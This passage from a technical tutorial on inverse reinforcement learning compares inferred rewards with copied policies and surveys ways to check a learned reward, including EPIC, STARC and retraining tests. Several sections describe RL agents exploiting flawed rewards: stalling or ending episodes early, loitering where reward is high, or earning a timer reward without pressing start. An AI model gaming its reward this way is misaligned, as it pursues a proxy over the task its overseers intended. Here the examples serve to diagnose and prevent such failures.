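An analyst can check the soft choice rule's predictions. If the driver takes B on 30% of mornings and her choices are independent, she should also take it on 30% of the mornings that follow a B morning. A figure of 70% would suggest a motive that lasts several days. If roadworks double the time difference between two otherwise similar routes, the log odds of choosing one over the other should also double.

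Even when these checks pass, the demonstrator may have held a false belief, since such a belief can fit the recordings perfectly. Identifying the kind of error usually requires asking the demonstrator a question or running a small experiment.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | She varies under identical conditions, corrects herself, and varies less when more is at stake | Keep the soft choice rule |
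| Hidden motives | Her choices follow something unrecorded, such as the day of the week, and she can name the reason | Record it and add a feature |
| False belief | Her estimates are wrong, and her choices change once she knows the facts | Fit the reward using her beliefs |
| Short planning | She chooses differently when the same consequence arrives sooner | Fit a shorter horizon or a lower discount |
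| Lack of skill | Her errors lean in one direction and shrink with practice | Give later attempts more weight, or rank them |

If no experiment is possible, the analyst can refit the reward under each plausible explanation and report the range. For the driver, the analyst would report that avoiding a turn is worth between 0.48 and 1.7 minutes.

An experiment would be easy to run in her case. Someone could show her that B takes 8 minutes and record her choices over the next 40 mornings. She should take B about 12 times if she already knew this, and about 26 times if she had believed B took 10 minutes. Chance would typically move either count by about three, so 40 mornings should be enough to tell whether she already knew.

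## When an inferred reward says more about intention than a copied policy

Inferring the driver's reward, unlike copying her choices, requires assumptions about her beliefs, her skill and how she discounts the future, and a wrong assumption about any of them can change the answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell named two uses for IRL: acquiring a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A copied policy may serve the first purpose. For the second, the usual argument for inferring a reward is that rewards are shorter than policies, separate what people want from what their circumstances allow, predict behaviour in new situations, and are easier to read, compare and correct. Each of these claims holds only under certain conditions.

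### Shorter descriptions

Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The Pittsburgh taxi model illustrates the succinctness, since it used the same 22 weights for every destination in the city. A table of choice probabilities for the same road network would need about 600,000 independent numbers for each destination.

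This comparison leaves out the map and the planning method that turn the weights into choices. Anyone who already has both can compute the whole table from the 22 weights. The saving is therefore large when many people and destinations share one map, but it may disappear when the map is used for only one task.

Whether a reward is shorter than a policy also depends on the features. Without features, a reward for the taxi network needs a number for each of the 900,000 transitions, which makes it longer than the policy. Rawat and Rust describe a reward model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. It improved route quality by 16–24%, but it is too large to be a short account of what drivers want.

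### Wants and circumstances

A student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two parking spaces for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watch an animation of his trip conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck. A policy copied from the trip would reproduce the detour and the Korean lunch, but it would contain nothing about the Mexican truck, which never appeared.

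The scenario comes from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. It builds on a theory that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out explicitly as a form of IRL. They propose that people explain actions by running a model of planning backwards. An observer assumes that others pursue their goals fairly efficiently, works out how likely the observed actions would be under each possible goal, and applies Bayes' rule:

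$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

The first factor on the right comes from a planner with a soft choice rule. The second is the observer's prior, which has to be strong because many goals fit any short piece of behaviour.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum review studies that found that infants in their first year expect someone to keep pursuing the same goal by the most efficient route when the obstacles change. By age five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that those people planned to maximize utility.

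For the 2017 experiment, the researchers varied the trucks present, the buildings, the starting point and the path. Sixteen participants rated how much the student wanted each kind of food, and what he had believed was in the far space. The researchers then compared the average ratings with the output of four models:

- The full model infers beliefs and desires together. Its student plans ahead, pays a small cost for each step and learns what is in a parking space only when he can see it.
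- The "true belief" model assumes that he knows from the start where every truck is, as ordinary IRL does.
- The "no cost" model makes walking free.
- The motion model ignores mental states. It predicts the ratings from whether the student moves towards each truck or towards another one, using ten fitted weights.

The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings across 73 scenarios.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
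|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The true-belief model does badly because it assumes the student already knows that the Lebanese truck is behind the building. Under that assumption, walking there and back is a pointless detour, which the model can explain only as noise. Leaving beliefs out of IRL therefore makes the inferred desires less accurate too.

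The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. The scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back after looking. Within a type, the full model's predictions had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07), so the model mostly captured the differences between types. The researchers had also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent.

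More importantly, the student was a triangle on a screen, so it had no real desires that participants could infer correctly or incorrectly. The experiment is good evidence that people explain behaviour in terms of desires, costs and beliefs. An inferred reward therefore has a form that people can understand and dispute, but the experiment doesn't show whether such a reward is correct.

### Situations nobody has recorded

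The new-road prediction and the damaged ant are cases where an inferred reward works and a copied policy could not. Inverse planning has the same advantage. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already used inferred goals to predict how an agent would act when its constraints changed.

Participants in a second food-truck experiment knew the agent's preferences but could not see the carts, and had to infer each cart's location from the agent's search. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91, while the motion model's was 0.61, even with 48 newly fitted weights. The motion model had matched the full model on beliefs in the first experiment, so a rule fitted to surface patterns can do as well as a model of planning on one task and much worse on another.

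Many comparisons of IRL with cloning do not test this advantage. In *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 21,936 people in Singapore, each of whom reported one day of activities and trips. They divided the day into 96 steps of 15 minutes and trained AIRL and a behavioural clone with the same policy network. When they simulated whole days for people whose records they had withheld, AIRL predicted the right activity for 80.4% of steps and the clone for 77.3%.

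Liang and colleagues attribute AIRL's gain of three percentage points to its assumption that people look ahead. AIRL is also trained by simulating whole days, which reduces drift and could also explain the gain. In either case, the people held out for testing faced the same conditions as those in the training data, so the gain is little evidence of how well either method would predict behavior after a new railway line opened.

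Policies can also generalise if their training data are broad enough. A cloned policy that takes the road map as an input and was trained on drivers' responses to hundreds of closures may handle the next closure without an explicit reward. Rawat and Rust accept the equivalent point in economics, that a model of behaviour alone can predict the effect of a change if past conditions varied enough. Where such records exist, copying takes less work and avoids assumptions about how people plan. Danish car taxes had hardly varied, so the economists who studied them had to estimate preferences to predict the effect of a change.

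Preferences also let them assess whether people would be better off. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A copied policy might predict how many cars people would buy, but it has no measure of benefit. The measure is only as good as the choice model, though, as the navigation app example showed.

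### A policy under another name

The strongest objection to preferring rewards over copied policies is that an unrestricted reward adds nothing to the policy. Setting $r = \log\pi$ fits any behaviour. Fu and colleagues found that the action-dependent rewards they learned often just encouraged new agents to mimic the demonstrator.

For a single choice, even a well-restricted reward is hard to distinguish from a policy. The two weights fitted to routes A, B and C describe what the driver cares about, but they also give a complete formula for her choice probabilities. An analyst could call that formula a policy and make the same prediction about road D. The two differ when one choice leads to others. A policy then has to specify what she does at each junction, whereas a planner can compute her actions from the reward and the map, and the result changes with the map.

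An inferred reward says more about intention than a copied policy because of the restrictions placed on the reward: it uses only a few features, depends only on states, or stays the same across several environments. It is therefore fair to criticize anyone who presents a flexible network's output as a discovery about motives. The inferred reward can still be informative, because a restriction can be a substantive claim about the person. For example, the claim that someone trades minutes against turns at the same rate all over town could be false, and recordings from another part of town could show that it is.

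### Beliefs, plans and commitments

A reward ranks outcomes, but when we ask what someone intended, we usually also want to know what they expected to happen and what they had decided to do. The student's walk shows how easily either desires or beliefs can explain the same behavior.

Suppose the walk round the building costs him $c$ and the walk back costs $c$ again. He values the Mexican and Korean lunches at $u_M$ and $u_K$, and thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability $p$. If it isn't, he will return to the Korean one. Going to look is worthwhile if

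$$p(u_M - c) + (1-p)(u_K - 2c) > u_K, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u_M - u_K > c\Big(\frac{2}{p} - 1\Big).$$

If he is 90% sure that the truck is there, a preference worth $1.2c$ is enough. At 50% it must be worth $3c$, and at 10% it must be worth $19c$. His path is the same in all three cases, so it could reflect a mild preference combined with high confidence that the truck is there, or a strong preference and little confidence.

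Changing goals and multi-step plans are also hard to represent with a single fixed reward for being in certain places. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and set off for her next destination. To account for these possibilities, their models allow goals to change over time or to include subgoals on the way to a final one.

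Commitments need similar treatment. If the driver has promised to collect a colleague on route B all week, she may keep to B through a traffic jam that would normally send her down A. An analyst can include the promise in the state and penalize breaking it. With enough such additions, a reward model can represent most of what we mean by intention. But each addition introduces another unknown, and the recordings already fit too many explanations. A reward fitted without these additions is better described as an estimate of what she favours, given the beliefs and plans the analyst assumed.

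### Weights that people can compare

When a reward has a few named parts, an analyst can use them to compare people with each other or with machines. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for politeness in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They draw on work by Jara-Ettinger, including a 2019 paper, that connects IRL with *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others think and want.

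In their task, a speaker has to comment on, say, a cake that deserves one star out of five. There are eight possible remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The model assumes a soft choice among them, with utility

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The three terms measure how well the remark conveys the truth, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it projects a chosen balance between honesty and kindness. That balance, $\phi$, runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). Including the noise level, the model has five parameters to fit, whereas a table of choices for five star ratings and eight remarks has 35 independent entries.

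In an earlier study, people told to be informative projected a balance of 0.49, and people told to be kind projected 0.37. Murthy and colleagues gave the same instructions to commercial language models of early 2025. The models' weights moved in predictable directions, but further than people's did. The weights suggest which considerations account for the two groups' different choices of words, whereas a table of remarks would show only that the words differed.

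The comparison assumes that the same model can describe how people and machines make choices. The evidence for this is modest. On held-out data from the language models, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters.

### Rewards written as code

Most deep IRL methods don't produce such readable rewards. A reward stored in a neural network can be as opaque as a policy stored in one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers several remedies. Jenner and Gleave transform a learned reward into an equivalent one that is easier to interpret, and Bewley and Lécué represent the reward as a tree of yes-or-no tests with a reward value at the end of each branch.

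Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the reward as a Python program. The method works as follows:

1. The language model receives some demonstrations and some trajectories from a random policy, and writes an initial set of reward programs.

2. A search procedure scores each program with AIRL's discriminator objective, which favours programs that give high rewards to demonstrated states and low rewards to the others. The language model then revises promising programs after seeing the states they scored badly. The best versions survive to the next round.

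3. If necessary, an RL agent trains on the best program, and its trajectories become further examples of what the demonstrator did not do.

Sapora and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms where an agent follows instructions such as "open the red door". With eight demonstrations per task, the programs learned to rank successful final states above all negative ones. Agents trained on these programs usually did at least as well as agents trained by GAIL with 2,000 demonstrations. On a task with two doors, for example, the agents trained on the programs succeeded every time, compared with 37% of the time for GAIL's agents.

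A learned reward program can rank the recorded states correctly and still be the wrong reward. In a task that required opening the door that matched a key, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the learned program and 79% with the true reward. In the two-door task, the language model also often proposed a reward that left out the order of opening. In a sorting task, it sometimes proposed one for picking up and dropping two balls, regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues report that a relevant counterexample easily fixes these errors in the proposed rewards.

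Their reward program for setting a timer on an Android phone shows how code makes a reward easier to inspect. It gives 0.2 for having the timer screen open, up to 0.7 more for entering correct digits in order, and 100 when the digits match the requested time. A reviewer can see at once that it gives the full 100 even if nobody presses start. If the reward were a neural network, reviewers might discover the same assumption only after an agent had exploited it.

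The timer program also reads the requested time from a written instruction. The demonstrations helped establish how to recognise success on the screen, but the goal itself came from the instruction. The language model has already learned a great deal about doors, keys and timers before it receives any demonstrations. This knowledge is probably why eight demonstrations are enough, and it has the same role as strong priors in inverse planning. It could also lead the model to infer a plausible purpose that the demonstrator did not have.

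Writing a reward as code does not guarantee an intelligible motive either. According to the program's comments for a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the reward includes a bonus when "feature 0" and "feature 1" are negative and when "feature 5" is positive, because these values are typical of the demonstrator. The code does reward a positive feature 5, but it subtracts twice the size of features 0 and 1 whether they are negative or positive, so a reader who trusted the comments would misunderstand the reward. Even the comments describe only how the demonstrator's states differ from the learner's, not what the robot should achieve. The method also had trouble with the many variables of a simulated humanoid, where agents averaged at most 5,921 with its rewards and 6,512 with AIRL's.

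### Simple models of complicated ones

Liang and colleagues tried to interpret a trained AIRL model instead of replacing its network. They fitted a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, to the AIRL policy's choice probabilities. The surrogate was a multinomial logit, which scores each possible activity with a weighted sum of features and converts the scores into probabilities. It predicted 77.5% of steps correctly, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of model fitted directly to the survey.

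This surrogate makes the policy readable, not the reward, so its coefficients are easy to misinterpret. For someone currently at home, the coefficient for work at the next step is −16.2. This reflects the model's rule that nobody can start a new activity without travelling first, but it could be misread as a strong aversion to work. The coefficient again mixes what people want with what their circumstances allow.

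To interpret the reward network, Liang and colleagues used it to score each step of people's days, grouped people with similar sequences of scores, and compared the totals for different kinds of day. Because their reward depends on the action, the scores may include arbitrary shaping terms. Adding up a day's discounted rewards cancels most of these, leaving

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

for a day of $N$ steps. Two days of the same person that begin and end in the same state are therefore safe to compare. Totals for different people are not, because the network also takes age, income and other personal details as inputs, so $\Phi$ can differ from person to person. The groups may partly reflect shaping as well.

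Researchers are also making policies more readable. *ORCAID* (2026) approximates a neural policy for continuous control with a small set of if-then rules, then uses the rules to improve the original policy. *ReShap* (2026) measures how often decision trees and simple regressions choose the same action as the policy they imitate, and includes a human study based on one of the trees. Such rules may be more useful than a reward for predicting when a machine will brake, but a reward is more useful for investigating why it brakes, if its terms refer to outcomes people recognise.

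### Copy, infer or ask

Copying a policy is enough when the same kind of people will face the same kind of choices, or when the records already cover the expected changes. A planner forecasting an ordinary weekday in Singapore could reasonably use the cloned policy, which came within about three points of AIRL and needed only supervised learning. Copying is also safer when nobody can justify a set of features or a model of how the demonstrator chooses, because a reward fitted without them may only restate the policy.

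Inferring a reward is worth the extra effort when conditions will change in a way that someone can describe, such as a closed bridge or a new tax, and the records contain nothing similar. It is also useful when the question is about benefit, or when people need to inspect and amend the objective before a machine optimizes it. In each case, the features should describe outcomes the person could plausibly care about, such as minutes saved, because a preference for saving time can carry over to a new road, unlike a preference for turning left at the station.

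Asking is best when the answer depends on a belief, a plan or a promise. Asking "Did you expect the Mexican truck to be there?" takes a few seconds and settles the matter more directly than observing any number of similar lunchtime walks. People describe their exact trade-offs less reliably, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledged about their own driving. It therefore makes sense to ask the driver what she knew and whether she had an errand, but to infer from her choices how many extra minutes she would drive to avoid a left turn.

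## Checking a learned reward before relying on it

A reward can predict a demonstrator's choices well and still be a poor goal for a new agent. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) found this when they fitted several models to 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. A linear reward, fitted by maximum causal entropy, gave the most realistic complete routes but predicted individual moves worst. Two neural-network rewards predicted moves better and trained better new agents, but the routes computed from them were 12 to 14 times too long. No single score is enough, so none of the checks below replaces the others. They are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

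### Predicting held-out demonstrations

The easiest check is to set some demonstrations aside before fitting, then compute the average log probability the model assigns to their actions. Holding out whole people or ships is better than holding out scattered steps, because steps from one trip resemble each other. On ships that the models had never seen, choosing at random among the valid moves scored −1.90 per decision. The linear reward scored −1.76 and AIRL in its original form scored −1.43, so AIRL typically gave the ship's actual move about 1.4 times the probability that the linear model did.

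A score near chance means that the features, the choice model or the training has failed, but a high score is only weak evidence about the reward. For example, a recurrent network that predicted each move from the voyage so far scored −0.82 without containing a reward. Shaping a reward also leaves the likelihood unchanged, as did the driver's false belief about route B.

### Matching the averages

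The next check compares the average features of trips simulated from the model with those of the held-out trips. Some difference is normal. For the driver who used routes A, B and C, minutes per trip have a standard deviation of 1.2, so her average over 100 trips has a standard error of 0.12. A gap of 0.2 minutes would therefore be unremarkable.

Fitting a linear reward forces the model's average features to match those of the training demonstrations, so this match is not evidence that the reward is correct. Comparing quantities left out of the reward is more useful. In the example where the driver never used road D, counting trips by road reveals an error that does not show up in the average minutes and turns.

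### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

AIRL's own policy learns while the reward is still changing, so its success doesn't show that the final reward can be used to train another policy. One can test this by freezing the reward, training a new policy from scratch, and scoring that policy by the true reward or by some visible measure of success. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) did this in the simulated maze used by Fu and colleagues, where scores closer to zero are better.

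| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look excellent when judged by the policies trained alongside them, but neither could train a new policy. Fu and colleagues had succeeded with a state-only reward in this maze, so a published success doesn't guarantee that another implementation will work.

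The Arctic study found the opposite. It tested a variant of AIRL that also infers a hidden preference for each ship. The variant's own policy reached the destination on only 4% of voyages, but new agents trained on its frozen reward did so on 59%. New agents trained on the state-only reward from AIRL's original form reached the destination on 81% of voyages. GAIL's discriminator would be useless as a reward after perfect training, but new agents trained on it still succeeded on 62% of voyages, presumably because real training stops short of that point.

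If an agent retrained on the learned reward performs badly, the cause may be the RL algorithm rather than the reward. Training a control agent on a known reward in the same simulator helps to distinguish the two. The learned reward can also be wrong even when the retrained agent performs well. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A closes, it goes to C instead of B.

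McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, called for more retraining tests after finding such failures in rewards learned from preferences. Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that repaired rewards trained new policies to near-optimal performance in three simulated tasks. But in one of them, glucose control, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends keeping the two lengths equal. This makes sense when using a reward, but a test of the reward should deliberately run longer to see whether performance falls.

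### Changing the environment

A transfer test repeats the retraining under changed dynamics, as Fu and colleagues did with the blocked maze and the damaged ant. It can reveal that a learned reward depends on the original environment's dynamics, which retraining in that environment cannot reveal.

Testing a learned reward in a changed environment checks it only for that change. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards that give the same best route past a cliff when every move succeeds. If the agent may slip, only one of them makes a detour away from the edge the best route. Adding slips therefore reveals the difference between the rewards, but moving the goal might not. The test should use a change similar to the one expected in use, such as a closed bridge.

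### Comparing rewards directly with EPIC

In a test problem with a known reward, an analyst can compare the learned reward with the known one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would count shaping and rescaling that leave the optimal policy unchanged as errors. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) removes these differences. It applies to rewards $r(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state.

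1. Choose a distribution over states and actions, such as a uniform one, and a set of transitions on which to compare the rewards.

2. For each state, compute $m(s)$, the average reward for leaving $s$ when the action and the next state are drawn independently from that distribution. Let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over states.

3. Replace each reward by its *canonical* form,
$$C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

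4. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen transitions. The distance is
$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$
which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

To see why shaping disappears, add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to $r$ and write $\bar\Phi$ for the average of $\Phi$. Then $m(s)$ changes by $\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s)$, and $C$ changes by

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s')\big) - \big(\gamma\bar\Phi - \Phi(s)\big) - \gamma\big(\gamma\bar\Phi - \bar\Phi\big) = 0.$$

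Scale disappears in the last step, because multiplying a variable by a positive number does not affect its correlations.

A small example uses the two-button world with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a true reward of 1 for each step in state 1. The "disguised" reward is twice the true reward, plus a shaping term with potential $\Phi(0) = 0$ and $\Phi(1) = 4$. The "arrival" reward is positive for moving from state 0 to state 1 and zero otherwise.

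| Move | True | Disguised | Arrival | True, canonical | Disguised, canonical | Arrival, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

For the disguised reward, $m(0) = 1$, $m(1) = -1$ and $\bar m = 0$, so the entry for moving from 0 to 1 is $2 - 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$. The disguised reward's correlation with the true reward is −0.71 before this step and exactly 1 afterwards, which gives a distance of 0. The arrival reward has a correlation of 0.45 and a distance of 0.53. An agent that maximises the arrival reward moves back and forth between the states and earns the true reward only half the time.

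The −0.71 is a reason for caution about simpler comparisons. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) correlated the raw rewards from nine methods with the true rewards over six tasks. The average correlation was 0.66 for AIRL and 0.77 for the paper's own method. A low correlation could reflect harmless shaping, so the paper's retraining tests on mazes and a simulated kitchen are better evidence.

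In the maze experiment, EPIC predicted which rewards would fail. The reward learned from comparisons was 0.06 from the true one, and the two AIRL rewards were 0.40 and 0.89 away. Gleave and colleagues also prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|r\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\|r\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ grows when the chosen transitions under-represent those the optimal policies make. The bound holds under new dynamics too, but it is loose. For the arrival reward it exceeds 90, and the actual loss is at most 0.67.

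### Weaknesses of EPIC, and its successors

EPIC can miss an error that lies outside the transitions it compares. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except near a spot behind the maze wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.017 with transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 with transitions from a skilled policy. It rose to 0.40 only with transitions from a mixture of the two policies, which often got around the wall and then wandered.

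Step 2 causes the opposite problem because it pairs states that may never follow one another. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that the reward learned for a home robot's teleporting across a room is likely to be arbitrary. Their distance measure, DARD, instead draws next states from a model of the dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses datasets that contain few of the possible transitions.

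Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC can also treat rewards as different even when they rank all policies the same way. In the example of the woman who tossed a coin between two restaurants, STARC treats rewards of 0 and 2 for the restaurants as identical to rewards of 1 for both, but EPIC does not. EPIC is more useful if someone might later replace the coin, and STARC is more useful otherwise.

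STARC is a family of distances between rewards that depend on the actual dynamics. Skalse and Abate used one of these distances to measure the effect of a wrong choice model. The worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns, is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance. Distances estimated from samples are less accurate. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked four alternative rewards correctly.

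Outside test problems, nobody knows the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. But this comparison can't detect a mistaken assumption that all the methods share. For example, if the driver was wrong about travel times, methods that all assumed the driver knew them would agree on the wrong penalty for a left turn.

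### The agent stalls, or ends the task early

GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, and the agent receives no reward after an episode ends. It can therefore collect more reward by prolonging the episode, whatever the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states, where the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator for these two paths gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and 0 for going back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total discounted reward is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the direct path.

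The reward $\log D$ is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode quickly. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the learner's steps from the demonstrator's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. AIRL also recovers the reward only up to an added constant, at best. This constant doesn't change which behavior is best when all episodes have the same length, but when episodes can end early, it changes how much the agent gains by continuing.

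An easy check for reward bias is to train an agent on a constant reward. Kostrikov and colleagues did this on Hopper, a task in which a robot must not fall over, by fixing the discriminator's output at one half. The agent reached about a third of the demonstrator's score without seeing a demonstration. Their remedy adds a state that the agent enters when an episode ends, and learns a reward for that state. On a robot-arm task with 600 human demonstrations, their method learned quickly, while GAIL's reward without this change failed completely. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that a problem remains when a task can end in several ways and only some count as success.

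### The discriminator is almost always right and the policy stops improving

Suppose the discriminator gives one of the learner's steps a 0.001 probability of coming from the demonstrations, and a better step 0.002. GAIL's rewards for the two steps are then about 0.001 and 0.002, which are too close together to guide learning. AIRL's rewards are about −6.9 and −6.2, which differ more, but because they are negative, the learner can increase its total reward by ending the episode early.

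The discriminator may have found a real difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the policy's, or it may have memorised quirks of the recordings. Scoring held-out demonstrations helps to show which. If they score much lower than the training demonstrations, the discriminator has memorised quirks. The usual remedies are a smaller network, a lower learning rate or regularisation.

### New policies fail where the original one succeeded

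The maze results above show this fault. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable on transitions from the policies trained alongside them, but not on those from an untrained policy. McKinney and colleagues found that the severity of such failures depends on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in its training data. Keeping samples from earlier policies, as Fu and colleagues did, is a partial remedy.

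### The agent settles somewhere no demonstrator went

Training raises the reward where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the learner goes. In states that neither visits, the network's reward is a guess. Because a new policy is trained to maximize this reward, it tends to reach states where the guess is too high.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a gridworld reward that closely matched the true one on the training transitions but encoded a different rule. When the scene changed, it gave wrong values, and in one case it would have drawn an agent to an object that destroyed the goal. Optimising a linear reward can also produce unintended behaviour. In the Arctic study, the rate at which new agents trained on the linear reward reached their destinations peaked at 38.5% of voyages, then fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward waters.

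Inspecting the states where the new agent receives more reward than any demonstration did may reveal the fault. Refitting the reward with the agent's trajectories as negative examples may repair it, but the next agent needs the same inspection.

### Half a million trained agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, such as making a robot walk and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what someone could expect from the best of 13 random settings of the other choices.

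Rescaling the inputs often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or RL algorithm, and it could help or harm. Dropout and weight decay, standard ways to stop a network from memorising, did nearly as well as techniques designed for adversarial training. Regularisation made little difference on the four easiest tasks, which earlier papers had often relied on. Without the extra end state, GAIL's reward did much better than the others on tasks where good behaviour lasts longer, but adding the state removed this advantage. This confirms that survival bias had contributed to GAIL's performance.

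Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had demonstrations from both people and RL agents. AIRL's reward formula worked best with the artificial demonstrators and GAIL's with the human ones. Human demonstrations also required stronger regularisation and smaller discriminators, and results improved when the discriminator did not take actions as input. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the reward formulas performed differently because of how they penalise mismatches. People could pause and stop when they chose, but the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly. In theory, AIRL's formula penalises the agent without limit for going where the demonstrator never goes, while GAIL's penalty is capped.

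The study covers only two tasks, but its results are a good reason to distrust settings tuned only on artificial demonstrators, and most of the evidence for AIRL relies on such settings. The study also scored imitation rather than the learned rewards. It found that AIRL's use of the policy's own probabilities hurt performance, mainly with an algorithm that reuses old trials, and that the shaping term made little difference. Fu and colleagues had introduced both features to make rewards transferable, but these scores do not measure transferability.

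Starting adversarial training from a cloned policy hardly helped, because the policy's performance collapsed early in training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain this finding in a more recent paper, *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They prove that cloning reduces the error due to the initial policy but not the error due to the random initial reward. They therefore start the reward at the log of the cloned policy's probabilities, which speeds up imitation. Because this initial reward only restates the policy, anyone who wants to keep the learned reward has more reason to test whether it transfers.

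### Small tests with known answers

A large experiment can fail for many reasons, so the cause is hard to find. *DERAIL* (2020) is a suite of simple tasks that each isolate one capability of a reward-learning or imitation algorithm. Its authors believe it is the first suite of its kind. They confirmed that performance is highly sensitive to implementation details, and they used the suite to refine an algorithm quickly.

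The gambling and two-button examples can also serve as checks. Code for the causal model should recover the gambler's true weight on money. If it returns a weight near 0.03, it is using the trajectory formula. An agent retrained on AIRL's state-only reward after the button swap should press the opposite buttons.

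## Learning preferences from records of everyday behaviour

In three studies, researchers have fitted rewards to records of ordinary life: the routes of Google Maps users, the trips of taxi drivers and the habits of people who read serialised fiction. Researchers in such studies have no true reward to compare the result against, so they judge it mainly by how well it predicts choices.

### Google Maps

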